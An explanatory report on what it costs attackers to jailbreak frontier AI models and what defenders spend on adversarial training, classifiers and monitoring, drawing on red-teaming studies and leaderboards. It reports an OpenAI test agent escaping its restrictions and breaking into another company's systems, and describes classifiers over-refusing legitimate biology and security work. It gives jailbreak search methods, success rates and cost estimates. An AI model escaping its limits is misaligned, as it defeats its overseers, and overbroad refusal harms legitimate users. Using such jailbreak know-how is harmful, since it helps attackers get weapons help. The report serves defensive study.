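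The researchers then combined the techniques that needed the least compute into a new attack and allowed it 20 calls per request against three closed models. It succeeded on 85% of the JailbreakBench requests against GPT-5, 80% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. For GPT-5, it needed an average of seven calls to the target, which ran on OpenAI's hardware, and seven to a drafting model with about 7 billion parameters. If each drafting call involved 1,000 tokens, the attacker's own computation came to about 100 TFLOP, or a quarter of a second on an H100.

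These results show that an adversary needs very little compute to break some closed models on general requests. JailbreakBench covers ten broad categories of harm, so the results don't show how well the same attack would work against classifiers dedicated to biology or cyberattacks. The number of target calls is also an incomplete measure. As He and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out the length and price of each call and the human work of writing templates, and the tests did not include multi-turn attacks.

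### The capability gap

An adversary who wants to make fewer calls can use a better drafting model. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how much this helps. They removed the safeguards from 22 open-weight models so they would cooperate, then used them to attack 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. For each pairing, they took the best result of four attack methods on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

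More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. Attack success was more closely related to scores in subjects such as psychology than to scores in science and engineering, perhaps because these attacks rely on persuasion. The researchers express each score *s* as its log-odds, ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)), and define the capability gap as the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. Their median curve is

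log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When attacker and target are equally capable, the curve gives a success rate of 31%. The rate rises to 72% if the attacker is one unit ahead and falls to 7% if it is one unit behind. The researchers also used the curve to forecast how often human attackers would succeed, assuming they would score 89.8% on the exam. Against a model that scores 95%, a person would succeed with about 11% of requests, and that figure would keep falling as models improved.

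Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores implied, so heavy safety training can outweigh the capability gap. Later evidence suggests that the curve can also underestimate an attacker's success. For an attacker that scores about 62%, like the strongest in the study, the curve predicts a success rate of only 5% against a target that scores 85%. Yet in tests by He and colleagues, one of the same four attack methods succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 calls, using a drafting model with only about 7 billion parameters. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different requests and judges, and Panfilov and colleagues gave every target an extra safety instruction. Still, a tenfold difference is hard to reconcile with a curve that depends on capability alone. The new attack by He and colleagues did even better with the same small model, which suggests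 that a well-designed method can make up for a large capability gap.

A more capable model is nevertheless one of the more useful things an adversary can get from compute, and someone else supplies most of that compute. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter drafting model with one ten times larger increases the H100 time needed from a quarter of a second to two and a half seconds. Training the larger model would take far more compute, but whoever released it has already done that. Each stronger open-weight model therefore improves the tools available to every adversary, and Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to re-test their deployed systems whenever one is released.

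### Attacks that carry over from one model to another

Developing an attack on a downloaded model saves calls to the target only if the attack works there too. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this by developing gradient-based attacks on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and trying them on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion. The attacks succeeded on 99% of requests to the small model but only 15% of requests to the larger one. Success on the larger model rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so more compute spent in the same way would not have helped much.

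Boreiko and colleagues had more success. They tried attacks built on small models on three GPT models and three large open-weight ones, most of which were vulnerable. Their best attack combines a hand-written template with text found by computer search, and the template may explain much of the difference. Panfilov and colleagues add that models trained specifically to attack one target often do badly against newer targets.

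An adversary who copies a jailbreak from someone else doesn't have to search for one. Boreiko and colleagues point out that their accounting would score a copied jailbreak at zero FLOP, and that it understates the effort behind some automated attacks because they start from text that people had already refined. They consider copied jailbreaks less valuable because developers are likely to patch them in newer models. That is a reasonable defence of the measure, but it depends on the developer finding out about the jailbreak. Until then, the FLOP count describes the compute the first person used to find the jailbreak, and everyone who copies it needs only to call the model.

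## What can developers buy with their compute?

A developer can spend compute on safeguards while training a model or while running it. Training the model to resist attacks takes a lot of compute once, while checking traffic takes a little on every request for as long as the model is in use.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a developer attacks its own model and then trains it to resist those attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how well this defence works as both sides use more compute. They trained open-weight models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting prompts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate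 from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

An attacker can respond by running the attack for longer. The researchers therefore worked out how much attack compute, *A*, would keep the success rate at 2% as the defence compute, *D*, increased. They plotted the two on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line for each model size. A straight line on such a chart corresponds to

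*A* = *k* × *D*^*s*

where *s* is the slope of the line and *k* sets its height. If the slope is 1, an attacker has to double their compute whenever the developer does. If it is 0.5, to take an illustrative figure, a hundredfold rise in defence compute forces only a tenfold rise in attack compute, because 100^0.5 = 10. A developer facing that slope who wanted to turn a $300 attack into a $30,000 one would have to multiply its spending on adversarial training by 10,000.

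The slope was below 1 at every model size studied, so doubling both sides' compute favoured the attackers. But with larger models, attackers needed more compute to overcome the same amount of defence compute. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it.

Some of this shift is probably because larger models take more compute to run, which is less of an obstacle for attackers when the target is a closed model running on the developer's hardware. But the slope doesn't account for one of the developer's advantages. One round of adversarial training protects against every attacker, while the attackers in this study had to start over on each prompt. With a universal jailbreak, they would not need to.

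Adversarial training also protects best against attacks similar to those used in training. Models trained on the strongest of three attacks resisted a weaker one too. When the researchers moved the attack text to a slightly different place in the prompt, the larger models kept most of their resistance, while the smaller ones lost much of theirs. When they moved it to the beginning of the prompt, no model resisted reliably.

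It is hard to know how far the slopes apply to a modern assistant. The chart covers a single task, identifying spam email, and the other adversarially trained models also did simple classification, such as deciding whether a film review was positive or whether two passwords matched. The researchers tested refusal of harmful requests only on models they had not adversarially trained themselves. They also note that their method of generating attacks for training was inefficient, and that a better one might make the slopes more favourable to the defender. Their results are more directly relevant to the classifiers that guard a model, which do a similar task.

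### GPT-Red

OpenAI has since tried a version of adversarial training with far more compute. Its *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model built to attack other models and trained at the scale of some of the company's largest post-training runs. (Post-training is everything that follows a model's initial learning from a large body of text.) GPT-Red trained alongside a varied group of defending models. It earned a reward when it made a defender fail, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting its attacks and completing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

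GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against its user. OpenAI compared it with human red-teamers on scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans found one in 13%. GPT-Red also took control of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

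OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol. The model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection benchmark, it failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI checked whether the model was safer only because it did less, and found no loss of ordinary capabilities and no general tendency to refuse legitimate requests.

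These are large gains, but the 0.05% figure measures resistance to the same attacker that GPT-5.6 Sol had trained against. GPT-Red also has weaknesses that may leave gaps in the training. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), it is poor at attacks that take several turns of conversation and limited in its use of instructions hidden in images. OpenAI still relies on people to test for both.

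The method makes good use of a developer's advantage in compute. A criminal group with $1 million almost certainly couldn't afford a training run of this size, and OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that nobody else can use it. But the results apply only partly to deliberate misuse. In prompt injection, the malicious instructions come from somebody with no authority over the model, so the model can learn to ignore any commands in the data it reads. Refusing to help a user with a weapon takes a different skill, because the model should normally follow the user's instructions and has to recognise that this particular request is harmful.

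### How classifiers work

Developers can add classifiers without retraining the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. The process starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes thousands of example requests and answers in each category. Software translates and rewords these examples and disguises some of them with known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic then trains smaller language models to distinguish the allowed examples from the blocked ones.

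In this first design, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's answer. The second updated its score after every token, so it could stop an answer partway through. On a large set of automated jailbreak attempts, the two classifiers together reduced the success rate from 86% to under 5%.

More compute also improved the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones, and ones trained on more data, caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. But a larger classifier takes more compute to run, and the pair of classifiers already added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer each request.

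*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first made the system more robust and then greatly reduced the compute it needed. Some attacks had got past the original pair of classifiers because the prompt and the answer each looked harmless when read alone. The researchers replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. The new classifier halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, but used 50% more compute than the pair.

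They recovered the cost by splitting the work into two stages. A cheap first stage screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second stage. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1 unit, the cost of the whole system is

cost = *c* + *f*

where *c* is the cost of the first stage and *f* is the share of traffic that it passes on. In the first version, the first stage was a language model about a third as expensive as the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43.

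In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already computed. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 FLOP per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The first stage therefore adds almost no compute. It passed 5.5% of real traffic to the next stage, which brings the total compute to 0.055, about an eighth of the previous version's.

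The table below compares the four designs. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Design | Compute relative to the original pair | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
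| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both language models | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final design would add about 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4. Developers can therefore get much more from the same compute by using it better, as attackers can.

The saving in compute is clearer than the gain in robustness. Testers of the final design found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the original pair's rate, the expected number would have been about 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also differed in their questions and bounties. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two language models, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

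The disguises attackers use to get past a classifier can make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of graduate-level science questions, it answered 74% correctly when asked normally, but only 32% and 49% under two disguises that attackers had used. This penalty may be disappearing. Adam Gleave, the co-founder and chief executive of FAR.AI, said in a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that more recent research at Anthropic had found almost no loss in some newer models.

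Gleave said that if he could have only one safeguard, it would be a monitor that reads the model's reasoning as well as its output. FAR.AI's technical report also recommends such a monitor. A monitor that reasons at length could easily use as much compute as the model it guards, so running it on all traffic might double the cost of serving customers. Running it only on the 5.5% of traffic that a probe flags would raise the cost by about 5.5%. If a second stage narrowed that to one exchange in a thousand, the monitor could use ten times as much compute as the main model and still add only 1%.

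### One per cent of all traffic

Even a 1% overhead costs a large developer a lot of money. If Anthropic used half of its December 2025 fleet to serve customers, roughly the proportion that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, that would be about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 5.2 billion H100-hours a year. At $2 per hour, this compute would cost $10.4 billion a year. Classifiers that add 1% would cost another $104 million a year, and classifiers that add 23.7%, like the original pair, would cost about $2.5 billion.

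Even the smaller sum is ten times the budget of a tier 4 operation on RAND's scale, but nearly all of it pays for checking harmless requests. If an amateur spends $1,000 on queries and the checks cost 1% of the price, the developer spends about $10 checking those queries. Two-stage designs improve this ratio by concentrating compute on suspicious traffic. If all the checking overhead falls on the 5.5% of exchanges that the probe flags, each flagged exchange gets checks worth about 18% of its price (1% ÷ 5.5%). The developer would then spend about $180 checking the amateur's queries if the probe flagged every one.

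Although the developer's total compute is enormous, it may use less to check an attacker's requests than the attacker uses to make them. The same checks protect against all attackers at once. The compute needed to run classifiers depends on the amount of traffic, so a thousand more adversaries would barely change it.

### The cost of refusing legitimate requests

A developer can also make a classifier stricter without using more compute, by lowering the score at which it blocks a request. The classifier then blocks more requests from honest users. Anthropic's first prototype, which no tester fully broke, would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted topics, adjusted the thresholds and improved the training data. The resulting classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

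Even a very low refusal rate affects mostly innocent people, because harmful requests are rare. A classifier that refuses 0.05% of requests refuses 500 in every million. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, only ten of the million are, so even if the classifier catches all ten, 490 of its 500 refusals (98%) are mistakes.

Anthropic has chosen to block many more harmless requests to its most capable models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. The company calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, since an attack that only slightly weakens the classifier unlocks requests that were probably harmless anyway. The classifier that Anthropic added before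 restoring access to Fable 5 also flags more routine coding and debugging.

The effect shows up in tests of the model's ability. Fable 5's safeguards reduced its score on one set of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%, and its rank from second to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. On a set of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on those the safeguards diverted to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, although the two groups of tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

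Anthropic at first hid a Fable 5 safeguard that limited help with developing advanced language models, but made it visible after sharp criticism from AI researchers. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might see more false alarms while the company refined its classifiers.

Reducing false alarms takes time and expert judgement as well as compute. Fable 5, for example, launched with a broad block on biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) recounts how staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulting outside experts and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or symptoms, but it still could not help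 with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers remained largely unable to use it for their work. Anthropic had released the model early with broad blocks because waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed access for everyone else by weeks or months.

### Why Gleave changed his mind

Gleave has worked on attacks against machine learning systems for a decade and contributed to the scaling study by Howe and colleagues. For most of that time he argued that attackers had the advantage. But in the 2026 interview, he said that when attackers seek detailed help with harmful requests over many turns, "it seems like it's defense dominant with the right technologies".

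His main reason is that this kind of misuse is harder to pull off than the attacks researchers have traditionally studied. To fool an image classifier, an attacker adds a little noise to a picture and needs a single wrong label. To get detailed help with a weapon, an attacker needs a language model to interpret the request correctly and keep giving useful answers for thousands of tokens, without the model refusing or a monitor flagging the exchange. Sharma and colleagues' simple model of a long project supports this argument. It assumes that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

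Gleave also emphasizes defence-in-depth and quick repairs. After someone finds a jailbreak, a developer can retrain an external monitor quickly and cheaply, whereas retraining the main model is slow and expensive. Attackers who use a new jailbreak heavily therefore risk having it patched, much as hackers do with a previously unknown software flaw.

The layers are not fully independent. Gleave worries particularly about probes, because an attack that distorts the main model's internal activity may defeat both the model's refusal training and the probe. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. Together, these points suggest that a probe works well alongside an external classifier but poorly as a replacement for one.

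His optimism is also conditional. He said that all current models can still be broken with enough effort, and that his own team usually needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the best-defended ones. He doubts that today's safeguards would stop a state or a very well-resourced criminal gang. Account bans add little for now because people can easily open or buy new accounts. His argument also doesn't cover an attacker who needs only one or two answers.

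Gleave makes an exception for dual-use work, where the same request could come from an attacker or a defender. A company testing its own network for weaknesses does many of the things an attacker would. Anthropic classes such testing as high-risk dual use and blocks it on Fable 5, though it acknowledges that security professionals do this work daily and that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation. Blocking dual-use work can hurt defenders. After an OpenAI test agent escaped its restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigators had to analyse the attack with an open-weight model because closed models refused to help.

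The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, suggested that a developer willing to use enough compute could settle many of these cases by having a second advanced model study the request and the customer's history. Gleave was cautiously optimistic, but said that some requests would stay ambiguous however long a model reasoned about them, because the missing information is about the person asking. He would like developers to build up a reputation for each account, under a pseudonym if necessary, and give established users the benefit of the doubt. Developers often can't do this now because some customers use resellers that, as far as he knows, don't pass on who is asking.

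## What does it cost to break a leading model?

Until recently, developers described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with their previous one. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, runs the same attacks on models from different developers and estimates the cost of breaking each one. The first edition covered four closed models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

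### How FAR.AI ran the tests

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers tested 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 picked by an expert.

They also wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are technical questions that would be dangerous to answer whatever the reason for asking, and the other half openly state a harmful purpose. Trying every combination on every request and every model would have taken more than two million attempts, so the researchers tested the combinations in three rounds. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half of them, they tried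 it on 24 new requests, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

Deciding whether a jailbreak succeeded is harder than it used to be. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to answer some harmful requests politely while leaving out the dangerous details, so a judge that only detects refusals would count these replies as jailbreaks. FAR.AI counted a reply as a jailbreak only if three automated checks found that it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist written for that request. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, the checks wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The counts below are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

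### What they found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Average cost per find | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | none found (estimated above $14,200) | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | none found (estimated above $14,200) | 0 |

An amateur in the lowest of RAND's five tiers, with $1,000 to spend, could afford the search on either of the two weaker models. The estimated cost for the two stronger models is above the second tier's $10,000 limit but only 1.4% of what a criminal group in the third tier could spend.

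The four models differ much less without a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 requests ten times without disguise and counted it as answered if at least one reply passed all three checks. Fable 5 answered none of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. A test without jailbreaks would have shown little difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two strongest models.

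Newer models were not always safer. Random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The security company F5 Labs found the same decline in its own ranking. In August 2026, it gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 70.28 and Grok 4.5 a score of 45.20, the lowest of any model it ranked. Fable 5 scored 98.01.

Biology was the exception. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it on any of the four models. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that developers started with biology partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it. He also said that safe and dangerous questions are easier to tell apart in biology than in chemistry. If he is right, Google and SpaceXAI know how to build stronger safeguards but have not yet applied them to other domains.

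Some of the biology result may be due to measurement error, though. The automated checks missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks in the human-labelled sample. At that rate, a combination that worked on all 72 requests would score only about 67%, below the threshold. The miss rate must vary between combinations, since ten of the expert's did pass the threshold for biology on Grok 4.3. But the biology safeguards on the two weaker models may be less effective than a count of zero suggests.

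FAR.AI's publicity overstates one result. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. In the technical report, the $58 is an average over jailbreaks that were universal in at least one of the five domains, and the report lists no universal jailbreak for biology.

### How to price a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing the amount spent on testing a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each come to about $3,700. The first round alone involved 40,000 attempts (1,000 combinations, each tried on 40 requests), so an attempt cost at most about nine cents on average.

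An average of this kind can mislead because an adversary needs one jailbreak, not 63. If all 63 were small variations on one idea, the model would have a single weakness, and an adversary who missed it would find nothing. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost of a first find:

cost = *c* × *a* × *n* × *r*

Here *c* is the price of one attempt, *a* is the average number of attempts per combination, *n* is the expected number of combinations an adversary tries before finding a reliable one, and *r* is a correction that exceeds 1 when the successful combinations are similar to one another.

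The estimate assumes that the adversary tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. For the survivors, the adversary extends the test to 103 requests, enough to establish with reasonable confidence that the jailbreak works at least 75% of the time. Suppose an attempt costs ten cents, 5% of combinations survive the short test, and one combination in 50 proves reliable. Then *a* is 8 + 0.05 × (103 − 8), or about 12.8, and the cost is $0.10 × 12.8 × 50, or about $64. If the successful combinations overlap so much that *r* is 2, the cost doubles to $128.

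The table gives the estimated cost of a first find in each domain.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | none found | none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 |

The average cost per find and the estimated cost of a first find can differ widely. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, the average was $24, the lowest of any domain, but the estimated cost of a first find is $206, the highest. Many near-identical jailbreaks would produce such a gap, since each one lowers the average without giving the adversary a new way to break the model. The cost also depends on the adversary's method. Someone who skipped the short test and ran every combination on 103 requests would spend between $719 and $954 on Grok 4.5 and between $1,900 and $6,200 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

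These figures are best read as orders of magnitude. When the researchers varied the length of the short test from one request to 30, the typical cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from $285 to $979, although the order of the models did not change. The prices also cover only queries by an adversary who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and exclude the work of collecting the building blocks and writing the software to combine them.

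### When the search finds nothing

The researchers found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could not estimate the cost by dividing by the number found. They instead used the rule of three, a standard statistical shortcut. If a share *p* of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of missing them in *N* random picks would be (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of about 3 ÷ *N*. After 1,000 random picks without a find, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of combinations work. The cost estimate assumes that the true share equals this upper limit, so it is the lowest cost consistent with the test.

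This is a weak guarantee. If 0.3% of the more than 100 million possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, there would still be more than 300,000 of them, built from the same 67 parts. An adversary might also be lucky, since at that rate someone who tried 100 combinations would have about a one in four chance of finding a universal jailbreak, at less than a third of the expected cost. The estimate also doesn't apply to an adversary who uses a technique outside the toolkit.

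The $14,200 figure also depends on how much testing FAR.AI did, not on how strong a particular model is. Timm and colleagues give the same figure for every domain in which they found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A larger test that again found nothing would have produced a higher one. The results therefore can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break, or how much harder either is than the two weaker models. The gap of more than a hundredfold that FAR.AI reports between the cheapest and most expensive models to break is a minimum.

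### What an expert adds

The expert had half as many tries, so the expert's advantage is larger in success rates than in raw counts. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. A random search would need about 16 combinations on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert would need one or two for either model. Most of the remaining cost would then come from confirming that the jailbreak is reliable, which takes 103 attempts, or about $10 at ten cents each.

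The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave attributes this to people still being better than an automated search at recognising a pattern that will generalise. Timm and colleagues required the expert to spread the 500 combinations evenly across 23 basic approaches, and the expert did not adapt them to any particular model or domain. A specialist free to concentrate on one target would probably have done better.

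### Adaptive attacks and the Minimal Standard

FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks, in which the adversary studies each response and adjusts the next attempt, because a separate search for each combination and request would have been too expensive. An adversary who wants one kind of help from one model doesn't need to run all those searches. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

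Tests of 15 closed models by the networking company Cisco suggest that a fixed test can miss much of a model's vulnerability. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.2% of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 11.2% of multi-turn attacks. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.7% and 24.7%. The three Amazon Nova models, however, were more vulnerable to single-message attacks, so a model's result on one kind of attack is a poor guide to its result on the other.

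Cisco also found that the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning settings. An adversary may find the models easier to break at a lower setting, if the developer offers one.

Because its test leaves out so much, FAR.AI treats passing it as a minimum rather than proof that the model is secure. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires that no known or easily discoverable version of the tested jailbreaks can reliably get practical help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Timm and colleagues say that developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several competitors already use. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail it, which shows that they have weaknesses that better engineering could have prevented.

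The standard partly fills a gap that GovAI identified in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Developers also disagree about which jailbreaks are serious. Gleave said that when his team reports what it considers a severe universal jailbreak, one developer may treat it as a top priority while another says that fixing it is not on its roadmap. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common scale that would grade jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use, much as security teams already score software flaws (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, 2026).

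FAR.AI's 360 requests are all harmful, so a model that refused everything would pass. Fable 5 came close to this on the plain versions of the requests, all of which its outer safeguards blocked before the model replied. GPT-5.6 Sol's outer safeguards blocked most of the biology and cyberattack requests but let through nearly all the chemical ones, which the model itself then refused. A fuller comparison would also count refusals of harmless requests. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that does this. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold under common attacks.

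### The models of late 2026

OpenAI and Google have released newer models since FAR.AI's tests. The security company Gray Swan publishes results for these models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, using jailbreaks that it collects through public competitions. Participants can adapt their attacks as they go, so the tracker covers some of what FAR.AI's tests left out. Its main measure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

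| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates show what an adversary without a universal jailbreak would face. They don't translate directly into a price for finding one, because a single success may be luck. At a 1.4% success rate, the adversary would need about 71 attempts per answer on average, or about 2,100 for thirty answers. At six cents per attempt, Fable 5's launch price for a short exchange, those attempts would cost less than $130. Some questions would be much harder than average and raise the total, but an amateur could probably still afford it. The bigger difficulty would be sending some 2,000 failed requests about chemical weapons without losing the account.

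Gray Swan's latest competition, held from 16 to 27 November, also shows how unevenly skill is distributed. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and about one message in 36 succeeded. Only 1,179 people (26%) broke any model, and they averaged 133 successes each. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### Expert time and the risk of detection

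The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) probably has the longest record of testing leading developers' safeguards. Its red team has spent more than two years posing as attackers and has broken every model it has tested. Some models, though not all, have become considerably harder to break. For example, people spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers and found only one fully successful method. At an illustrative $50 per hour, that labour would cost more than $185,000, far more than the queries.

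In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that testers had automatically broken two strong systems. One attack cost about $330 but took about 660,000 queries, which repeatedly triggered the safeguards. FAR.AI spent a similar amount for each universal jailbreak it found on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the AISI attack was far more visible. It sent about 300 times as many queries as FAR.AI's random search, which used about 2,200 first-round queries per universal jailbreak on that model.

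The testers used accounts that were exempt from bans, and UK AISI expects that an ordinary account would have been closed. A cautious adversary who sent only 1,000 queries a day would need almost two years to complete the search. A faster search would require many accounts. If the safeguards flagged half of the queries and the developer closed each account after 100 flags, the search would use up 3,300 accounts.

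The cost this adds depends on the price of an account. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave suggested requiring a minimum deposit, which would make replacing accounts expensive without making users prove their identity. If each of those 3,300 accounts needed a $20 deposit that was lost when it closed, the $330 attack would cost more than $66,000. A deposit would add very little to the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 with a few hundred queries. Monitoring and account rules therefore protect a model most when its other safeguards already force an adversary to make many attempts.

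### Does a jailbroken model keep its abilities?

A jailbreak is less useful if the model gives worse answers afterwards. Researchers at ETH Zurich, including Kristina Nikolić and Florian Tramèr, called this loss the "jailbreak tax". In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), they jailbroke a model trained to refuse mathematics, a convenient substitute for dangerous subjects because the answers are easy to mark and harmless to publish. According to The Cognitive Revolution, accuracy fell by up to 92%. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), by Daniel Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, found that the loss almost disappears in newer models.

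Both findings could be right. The 92% figure is the largest loss the ETH Zurich team observed, so other jailbreaks caused smaller losses. A more capable model may also interpret a convoluted prompt more easily and still have enough ability left to answer well. Timm and colleagues interpret the newer work this way and conclude that developers can't rely on the loss for safety.

The type of safeguard may matter too. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, disguises that attackers had used against classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on science questions from 74% to 49% or less. Even a fall to 49% would badly hinder someone who needed a long series of correct answers. If a project depended on ten answers, each as hard as those questions, the chance of getting all ten right would fall from about 5% to less than 0.1%. If newer models lose almost no accuracy, this protection will disappear,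 starting with the models whose help is most valuable.

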